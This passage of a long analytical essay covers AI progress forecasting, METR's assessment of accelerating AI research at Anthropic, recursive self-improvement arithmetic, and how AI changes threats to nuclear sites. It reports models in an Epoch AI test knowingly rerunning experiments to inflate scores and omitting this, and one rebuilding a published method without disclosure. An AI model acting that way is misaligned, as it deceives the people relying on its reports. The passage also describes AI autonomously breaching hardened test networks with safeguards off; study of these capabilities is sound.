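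Counted in doublings, that adjustment accounts for a little under a third of her error on algorithms, and the rest came from the evidence itself. Alexander explains that matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy, with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced models still had plenty of room to improve. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary widely, so the 200% is uncertain, but even a doubling every year would be far above 30%.

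On computation per dollar, Cotra had the growth rate right but the starting level wrong. By her own 2022 account, which Hadshar quotes, there were three causes:

- She used NVIDIA's V100 as her reference chip, but its successor, the A100, offered two to three times as much computing per dollar.
- She used public rental prices, but large companies paid two to three times less.
- She assumed that developers would use a third of a chip's speed, but they learned to use about half.

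Together these made her starting level 6 to 14 times too low. This matters less than the error on algorithms because it doesn't compound. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it makes up even a 14-fold shortfall in about two years.

Leaving out the length of training runs may not matter much either. A company that runs the same chips for twice as long does twice as much training, but Cotra priced computing by the hour, so a longer run costs more in her model.

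A rough calculation shows how much the growth rates matter. If the largest training runs must increase by a factor of G and effective compute grows g-fold a year, the wait is

years = log G / log g

Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to Cotra's middle estimates at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. At 3.6-fold a year, that takes 22 years. At 10.7-fold it takes 12, and correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 13. (Cotra's own date was later than 22 years because she expected growth in spending to slow after 2025 and hardware progress to level off eventually.)

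### Was the target wrong too?

Crox reports in *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) that Epoch AI's growth rates alone moved the date in Davidson's model only from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, the date Alexander attributes to the new rates, Crox also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That reduced the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32, a change he calls "more debatable".

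Cotra also thought she had set the bar too high. In August 2022 she moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040, and *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) lists this first among her reasons, which are roughly in order of importance. She had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, but now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research. If that made research ten times as fast, the next ten years of work would take one.

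Her next reason was that such a model might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. She had expected that learning so efficiently would require training on long tasks. If short tasks are enough, the compute needed falls by several orders of magnitude.

She also listed reasons for a later date. One was that companies had done less to sell language models than she had expected, which made her wonder whether the models were less impressive than they seemed. She wrote this three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

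The growth rates explain much of the gap between Cotra's date and today's forecasts, but no one can know how wrong her target was until the AI she was forecasting is built. Her report also treated uncertain rates as single numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argued that this made the model overconfident, because rates such as algorithmic progress could turn out much higher or lower and could change over time. Using a range for each rate would have raised the probability of early dates, even if the median had stayed the same. Cold Takes, a blog that explained the report to general readers, had warned that AI could arrive much sooner than the model implied.

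### Common mistakes

Benjamin Todd, whose forecasts for mathematics and programming were far too low, says he misread growth on a logarithmic scale. He had not fully appreciated that, on that scale, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

That rule stops working at high scores, since a score of 60% can't double. Over their whole range, scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey relied on this when they forecast SWE-bench Verified, which already stood at 72%. Epoch AI reports that they expected it to keep climbing steeply to about 90%, but it reached only 81%.

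Todd also wrongly expected progress to return partway to its slower pre-2024 trend. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the two trends. Progress then stayed on the faster one. His compromise was reasonable with only a few months of data, but forecasters kept making the same adjustment as evidence for the faster trend grew. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes a researcher who had expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, then changed his forecast to considerably faster.

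Outdated figures caused a simpler error. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters had to predict the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing at the end of 2024. Many started from an old Wikipedia article that the question cited. Five of the eight forecasters on one team used faulty data, according to the team's summary, which Hadshar quotes. Another team member noted that most forecasts were for prices "worse than the already achieved results". These forecasters had effectively predicted that computing would become more expensive, probably without meaning to, an error they could have avoided by checking a current price list.

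Forecasters also judged how hard tasks would be for a model by how people do them. On OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, those with low forecasts thought a model would need to understand what was on the screen, which language models did badly. Much of the work didn't require the screen, because a model can change a document by typing commands. The median forecast was about 13 points too low.

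The same habit can make forecasts too high. An Epoch AI writer expected AI to score well over 50% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 and thought 75% was plausible, because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The best score was 40.7%. The problems' difficulty for people was a poor guide to which ones AI would solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer without a full proof.

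Todd made a related error about mathematical research. He thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas, as there often is for people. That was one reason he thought AI was so unlikely to solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027.

Some forecasters didn't extrapolate. The AI Digest survey's largest benchmark error was on Cybench, the set of hacking problems, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Of the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts, many said only that the problems looked hard, without using the earlier scores. Others thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

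Tournament participants who gave low forecasts of spending reasoned similarly. They multiplied the cost of recent training runs by a modest amount. Others, whose forecasts were higher, looked at what large companies could afford or at what governments had spent on projects like the Apollo programme. Some participants suspected that the recent spending was mostly for show and that companies would soon spend more sensibly.

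Forecasters may also discount results that sound too strange. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. But when Hadshar's colleagues asked them directly for the probability, defining the term as a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%, the median answer was 3.75%. The superforecasters probably rejected some of Cotra's other assumptions, which explains part of the difference. But they also gave only a 3% chance of such growth by 2100, which can't be lower than the chance by 2070, so they don't seem to have thought hard about either number.

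### Could the record be misleading?

Researchers usually build benchmarks from problems that current AI systems fail, so scores start low and forecasts can be too low by much more than they can be too high. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when Steinhardt's forecasters predicted it would rise to 12.7%. Because the best score can't fall, their forecast could have been at most six points too high, but up to 87 points too low. This affects the size of the errors more than how often forecasts are too low, since a good median forecast is too low about half the time however hard the test is.

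Choosing hard problems may also help explain why so many forecasts were too low. If researchers pick the tasks that AI does worst, developers have obvious weaknesses to fix, and scores on those tasks may rise faster than AI's general ability. Broader sets of questions give a more balanced result. In Grace's 2016 survey, which covered tasks ranging from laundry to writing novels, as many milestones arrived later than forecast as earlier.

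Another possible explanation is that developers train their models to do well on popular tests. According to Epoch AI, some people's whole job is to raise the score on SWE-bench Verified, and Anthropic often lists it first when it announces a model. If this training were the main reason forecasts were too low, scores should have exceeded forecasts by the most on that test. But it was the only one of the survey's five benchmarks on which the median forecast was clearly too high. The median was furthest below the actual score on Cybench, which respondents thought companies would rather not advertise. Respondents had allowed for the extra training on SWE-bench Verified, though, so it may still have raised the scores. Training for tests can't explain why respondents also underestimated revenue, which depends on customers.

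People also choose which forecasts to remember. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists earlier predictions that compared computers with the brain, including those of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that general AI would arrive by 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Anyone who took Moravec's first forecast as typical would conclude that forecasters expect AI too soon. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what AI would be like in 2026 suggests instead that forecasters can be about right, since Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate". Cotra's report is a selected example too, as it attracted a retrospective partly because its date now looks late.

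Even questions chosen in advance may tell us little if their outcomes are closely linked. If n outcomes all have a correlation of r with one another, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. The tournament's four AI questions all depended on better language models. If their correlation was 0.8, which is only a guess, they amount to about 1.2 independent results. That is enough to show that most participants misjudged language models between 2022 and 2025, but far too little to establish a general bias about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their views on long-term risks.

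### The climate forecasts

The tournament's participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper, and carbon removal from the air to be far greater, in 2024 than they actually were.

In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better record on AI may therefore owe as much to optimism about their own field as to knowledge of it. Raising every technology forecast in response to the AI results would have made the climate forecasts worse.

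The need for infrastructure and customers may explain why forecasts were too high for cheap hydrogen and carbon removal but too low for language models. A forecast that a language model will pass a test comes true as soon as one company trains a model that passes. Cheap hydrogen and carbon removal need factories, electricity and paying customers, which take years to arrange even when the technology works. AI forecasts were also too high where progress depended on the physical world, as with driverless cars and household robots.

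## Will the pace hold?

AI's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up since 2024, probably twice, and most measurements show no sign of it slowing. It may speed up further, because AI now helps with AI research. How much further depends on whether that help grows faster than the research gets harder. Forecasters disagree about this so much that their dates for broadly similar systems are more than twenty years apart.

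### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress before the best models saturate it. Epoch AI gets around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues explain the method. Each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the model's expected score is

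score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above that level should score 73% and a model one unit below it 27%. A larger α makes scores rise more steeply with ability.

Ho and colleagues found the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can then be compared on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. If older models were tested only on easy benchmarks and newer ones only on hard benchmarks, the scores of models in between, which were tested on some of each, show how much harder the hard benchmarks are.

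The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's published version gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 had both reached 166 by October 2026, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which tied for first.

One number can't capture everything a model does. Some Claude models score better on programming tests than the index predicts and worse on a test that uses images. The benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Still, the index matches METR's time horizons fairly well. One extra unit of ability on its original scale corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long.

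On this scale, the pace of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year from April 2024. That could have been a false alarm, so it needed support from a different method. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of several records and checked how well each one predicted what came next. On three measures (the index, METR's 50% time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictions came from using one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

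A fourth measure, based on the benchmark WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives models no outside tools and five attempts to submit working code. Developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions, which may explain the difference, but Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

Several curves that keep getting steeper fitted the first three measures almost as well as the straight lines did. Progress clearly sped up, but these data can't show whether the rate rose once or is still rising.

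### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They interviewed around 15 employees and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. The records covered unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models and was not given the chance, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

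The main measurement METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
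| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Two years at 1.3 times the old pace would bring 2.6 years' worth of progress at that pace, and two years at 3 times would bring six. Epoch AI's index had already sped up by about the time the earlier period began, so METR's doubling comes on top of most of that change.

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers. The benchmarks are also close to saturation, and METR doesn't know how well the result applies to messier work.

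Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule out a single jump with no lasting change in the rate of progress. He acknowledges that the scores of public models alone could fit that explanation, with the jump coming when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR has not published its reasons for the 80% figure.

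Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the full case is stronger than the published one, but METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

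Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is at roughly that level. It is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may already have crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

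A doubling was more than most forecasters had expected. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. In August, even the fastest version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

### Contrary evidence

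Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own work in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026. According to Decrypt, the company's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing and more investment.

Six weeks later the company's account sounded different. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google had released four of them between 13 October and 18 November.

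Both statements could be true. A company can release models more often without their abilities rising faster. AI's help may also have only offset the growing difficulty of research, which would keep the index rising at a steady rate even as AI did more of the work. A measured index is better evidence about the rate of progress than an interview, so Google's October figures remain the best published reason to doubt that Anthropic's speed-up is typical.

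*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of whether AI can do research alone. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method, giving each model 3,000 hours of processor time. It compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or could search the internet.

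Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain by a generous count, but only 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for much slower training and excluded gains from outside the task's scope. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance, and their reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them.

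Two newer models had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the published method without disclosing it, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method and stopped after several experiments failed. Fable 5 could not match the original score even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

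Epoch AI's test covers a single invention and measures what AI can do alone. METR also found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life". AI can still make a researcher faster by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. A company could therefore speed up its research a great deal even if its models fail Epoch AI's test.

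### How AI could speed up its own improvement

If AI speeds up research, better models arrive sooner and speed it up further. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which this feedback compresses many years of progress into months, and notes that disagreement remains.

A small example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose the first generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each new generation doubles the speed of research. The table gives the months each generation takes under four assumptions.

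| Generation | No obstacles | Each needs 1.5 times as much research as the last | Each needs twice as much | 3 months of each can't be shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.8 | 12 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 12 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Total | 23 | 37 | 60 | 32 |

With no obstacles, any number of generations would fit into 24 months, which is the extreme version of the argument. If each generation needs twice as much research as the last, AI's help exactly cancels the extra difficulty and the pace never changes. In general, if each generation multiplies the speed of research by s and the amount needed by h, then

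months for generation n = 12 × (h / s)^(n − 1)

Progress accelerates only if s is larger than h. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss whether the real feedback is strong enough.

#### How much faster researchers must be working

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping people if it has doubled the overall pace. She starts from the premise that researchers improve algorithms, which are only one part of effective compute. The other part, training compute, hasn't grown faster.

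Suppose effective compute used to double four times a year, twice from more training compute and twice from better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, reaching eight doublings a year would require six from algorithms, which would have to improve three times as fast as before. Cotra's own range is two to three times.

Her second step is that researchers also need processors to test their ideas. In a simple model that treats both as equally important,

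pace of discovery = √(research labour × computing for experiments)

Tripling the pace with the same computing power then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra calculates a range of four to nine times, but raises her estimate to about ten because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

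Other evidence gives a much lower minimum for the gain in labour. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that researchers' total output more than doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. In the example above, doubling the labour would make algorithms improve only 1.4 times as fast and raise the overall pace by about 20%. Either the true gain in labour is far above Kwa's minimum or AI explains less of Anthropic's speed-up than METR thinks.

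#### What could slow it down

The clearest limit is computing power for experiments. AI can multiply the number of ideas a laboratory wants to test much faster than the laboratory can buy processors. Growth in the computing power sold each quarter has already slowed, and shortages of memory and electricity could slow it further, which would also slow growth in training compute. If training compute in the example doubled once a year instead of twice, algorithms would have to supply seven doublings a year to keep the total at eight.

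Some work also takes a fixed amount of time. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast still has to wait weeks or months for pre-training to finish. In the table's last column, the three fixed months make up 25% of the time for the first generation but more than 80% for the fifth.

Cotra's point about easier ideas also means that a faster pace won't last automatically. A laboratory that makes discoveries twice as fast also uses up the easy ones twice as fast. Its human workforce still grows at about the old rate, so AI's contribution must keep rising to maintain the new pace.

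Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration over the next year. This is relevant because METR saw internal data on computing and training, but Anthropic removed the details from the published version.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

On 10 November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast dates were the earliest in the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's assessment was the largest reason for the change.

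They used several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each index point helps research | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
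| Use the project's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's figures, so one error could move several dates at once. The full model had also treated the speed-up as very unlikely, and the forecasters could not establish why it was wrong. When they also required it to match a smaller AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 in May, its dates moved later.

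The expert panel's forecast is much later. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

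The panel's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the panel was more doubtful than the date suggests. Multiplying by the 80% chance of that happening gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians.

The two groups were also forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project has a second milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", which is closer to the panel's.

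| | Superhuman AI researcher | Top-expert-dominating AI | The panel's AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | AI research | virtually all tasks | every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | better than the world's best researchers without AI | better than top experts | better than 90% of professionals on at least 90% of useful tasks |
| Other conditions | none | none | on sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
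| Forecast | likely in 2027 | 35% to 65% before 2028 | 50% by 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

Differences between the milestones explain little of the disagreement. The first milestone, automating one occupation, is easier than the last, automating all of them. But the AI Futures Project also gives roughly even odds before 2028 to top-expert-dominating AI (middle column), which has to meet a higher standard than the panel's AGI.

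The panel's extra conditions could account for some delay. A company might use such a system internally before selling it, running costs might start too high, and panellists might take time to agree that it qualifies. But prices for a given level of performance have been falling by a factor of about 13 a year, so the cost limit would probably add a year or two at most. Even if the three conditions added five years in total, most of the gap would remain.

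Timing explains a little more, because the panel answered six months before METR published its assessment, which moved the AI Futures Project's dates by a year or more. The panel had been changing its mind slowly until then. Its members rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

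Most of the gap is therefore a real disagreement about how strongly AI's help will compound and how quickly skill at well-specified tasks will spread to other work. The panel has underestimated progress on near-term benchmarks, while the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario overestimated progress on most measures. Neither result settles the disagreement, because neither tests a forecast about the automation of whole occupations.

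The AI Futures Project's date also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a slowdown on 12 September (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). If companies or governments did slow development, AI could miss the date without having reached any technical limit.

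## How soon could faster AI change the threat to a sensitive site?

AI has already changed the threat to the computers at sensitive sites. By spring 2027, anyone may be able to download a model that breaks into networks as well as the best public models of autumn 2026. The threat to walls, doors and guards has changed much less, because recent progress in AI has not made physical barriers easier to get through.

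### Detect, delay and respond

Security engineers divide the protection of a site into three functions. Detection means noticing an intruder and confirming that the alarm is real. Delay is the time that fences, doors, walls and distance add to the intruder's journey. Response is the arrival of enough guards or police to stop the intruder. The responders arrive in time if

delay remaining after detection > time to confirm the alarm + time for responders to arrive

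Barriers give guards time to respond only if the intruder reaches them after being detected. Suppose the barriers between a site's first alarm and its most sensitive room would hold an intruder for 12 minutes. Staff need two minutes to confirm the alarm and guards need another eight to arrive, which leaves two minutes to spare. If the alarm comes only after the intruder has passed five minutes' worth of barriers, the guards arrive three minutes too late, even though the barriers haven't changed.

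| Function | What provides it | Dependence on computing |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | sensors, cameras, identity checks, staff who judge alarms | high |
| Delay | concrete, steel, distance | low, apart from electronic locks |
| Respond | guards, police, vehicles | low, apart from communications |

AI therefore affects detection most, and could either improve or weaken it. Nilsson lists uses for both sides. Attackers might use AI to estimate a site's delay and response times, or to produce false identity data that an access system accepts. Defenders might use it to recognise faces at a gate or to find weaknesses in their own protection. Defenders have one clear advantage because they know the true delay times and can rehearse the response.

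The same three functions apply to a computer network. Monitoring software detects an intruder, passwords and divisions between networks delay the intruder, and staff respond by cutting connections or shutting equipment down. But here the delay is mostly the time an attacker needs to find a way past each barrier, and AI can shorten that time.

### How quickly a capability spreads

A new ability usually appears first in a model that only its developer can use, then in one that paying customers can use, and later in an open-weight model. The last step matters most for security, because a developer can monitor its customers and cut them off, but can't do either to someone running a downloaded model on their own machines.

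Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

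Some of the difference between three months and six or seven may come from what was measured and when. Raschka used general benchmark scores, while Epoch AI looked at cybersecurity. Epoch AI also did so seven weeks earlier, and one strong new model can suddenly shorten a gap. There are also reasons to expect a longer delay in cybersecurity. Breaking into a network takes many steps, so a small difference in reliability has a large effect. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 50 steps in a row 61% of the time, but at 98% this falls to 36%. Developers can also improve open-weight models by training them on the answers of stronger models (distillation), but closed models that refuse to help with hacking provide fewer answers to train on.

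OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models remain six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one should match its hacking skills in March or April 2027. That model would be due now if the lag shrank to the general figure of three months. Both dates are based on rough averages, and a single release could come earlier or later.

Hostile states may not have to wait, since they can develop their own models or steal them, but terrorists may take longer. Only a minority of terrorists take up new technology as soon as it appears, according to *Evolving Security Threats and Advanced Security Technologies* (Halverson, Ackerman and Hoodjer, 2018), a report for the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), which trains people who protect nuclear sites. Most attackers are therefore likely to start using a new ability some time after it becomes available.

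### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and measures how far AI can get into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended test network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still failed every attempt at the institute's hardest network.

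On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that these two newer OpenAI models had succeeded without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses, and both did original security research to succeed. This makes the range a harder test than Cybench, whose hacking problems are designed to be solvable.

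Three conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be:

- OpenAI's safeguards, which normally block such requests, were off.
- Nobody was defending the network while the models worked.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.

The first condition matters least for a forecast. People who run an open-weight model can usually remove its safeguards, so a test without them is a fair guide to what users will be able to do with such a model. The second condition matters most because, in the terms used for physical sites, the institute tested delay without detection or response. The result shows that a hardened network no longer delays the best models for long, but a company that notices an intruder can disconnect machines and change passwords. The test did not measure how well the models would do against such a response, or whether they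 could have gained the extra access themselves.

A company network also differs from the systems that run a reactor. Nuclear operators separate these systems from office computers, and plants have protective equipment that shuts the reactor down if something goes wrong. But in a white paper on cyber risks to nuclear sites, the industrial security company Dragos and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation warn that as operators replace decades-old equipment, they can rely less and less on an "air gap", meaning no connection at all between control systems and other networks.

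Even with these limits, only eight months passed between the first success on the weakly defended network and repeated success on the hardened one. The attack is also cheap, and it will get cheaper if the price of a given AI ability keeps falling about 13-fold a year.

### A laboratory trial and the drone question

AI's effect on physical work looks much smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. A model had already matched leading virologists on questions about laboratory work, but such a model evidently helps a beginner much less than you would expect from its score.

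The models in the trial were more than a year old by late 2026, and AI has improved a great deal since. The trial was also small enough that it could easily have missed an improvement that might matter if many people tried. If the researchers had split the novices evenly and 40% had succeeded without AI, the success rate with AI would have had to be about 62% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

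The network tests and the laboratory trial aren't directly comparable. In the tests, AI worked alone and entirely on computers, where it could make thousands of attempts and learn immediately whether each had worked. In the trial, it advised beginners who had to do delicate work by hand and might wait days for a result. An attack on a nuclear plant could involve both kinds of work, and AI's help with the physical part would probably improve more slowly.

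The difficulty of physical work is also why Nilsson doubts that a drone could reach a plant's vital areas, which contain the equipment or material whose sabotage could release radioactivity. She considers this a major challenge even for a small group of people, and a machine would need several advanced abilities at once. She wants planners to work out how long the barriers would delay a drone, which is the delay condition applied to a machine instead of a human intruder.

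Later evidence supports her doubts about a machine that must move through a building. Robots still fail at almost nine in ten household tasks, and homes lack the guards and reinforced doors of a sensitive site. A robot that unreliable would also give defenders many chances to notice it.

Drones that stay outdoors can cause damage without entering a vital area. In February 2025 a drone hit the steel shelter over the destroyed reactor at Chernobyl, and that December the IAEA reported that the shelter could no longer confine radioactive material, although its main structure had no permanent damage. In August 2025 Russia's Kursk plant reported that a drone shot down at the site had exploded and damaged a transformer, which cut one reactor's output by half. Neither event shows what AI adds to the threat. Both happened during a war between states, and a site's own guards are not normally expected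 to defeat an army.

### What nuclear security specialists expected in 2018

The 2018 WINS report followed a workshop in Vienna with more than 50 specialists. Halverson and colleagues looked 20 years ahead and covered seven technologies that could help attackers or defenders. In a main text of some 40 pages, they gave artificial intelligence about one page, drones about two and cyber threats about three. The other four technologies were remotely operated weapons, enhanced human performance, computer simulation and biometrics.

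By 2026, British officials ranked AI much higher among threats. Dragos and ONR listed it as one of five short-term risks to the civil nuclear sector that year, along with espionage, ransomware, more connected equipment and deepfakes that help attackers gain initial access. They expected malicious software that works on many kinds of industrial equipment in 2027, and threats from quantum computers to encryption in 2028. ONR says it wrote *Emerging cyber security and information assurance threats and risks* to help the companies it regulates prepare for the next three years.

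Page count is a crude measure of what people expected, and a short treatment could still have been a good one. The 2018 report came out a year before GPT-2, the earliest model for which METR estimates a time horizon. Giving AI the same weight as biometrics that spring was in line with the evidence. Eight years into the 20-year period the report covered, that weight looks far too low for cyber threats but much closer to right for physical attacks.

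The report's history of past attacks is less out of date. Halverson and colleagues studied 80 high-profile plots to breach security at nuclear facilities. Only 38 involved people with violent intentions, and 26 appeared to be terrorist plots. Criminals were the largest group of perpetrators, at a quarter of the total. Many violent attackers and peaceful protesters got past a perimeter, but the more recent jihadist plots all failed.

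Insiders took part in at least a quarter of the 80 cases. An insider has already passed many of the barriers that cause delay, and guards have no reason to raise an alarm when an employee walks in. AI can worsen this problem by helping an outsider pose as an employee or persuade one to help, though it can also reduce the problem by detecting unusual use of access.

### Official warnings in 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, publishes forecasts about AI and hacking. These forecasts are unusually easy to check because British intelligence assessors give fixed meanings to words such as "likely". The table shows what the words mean on the standard scale.

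| Forecast | Made | Due by | Wording | Probability |
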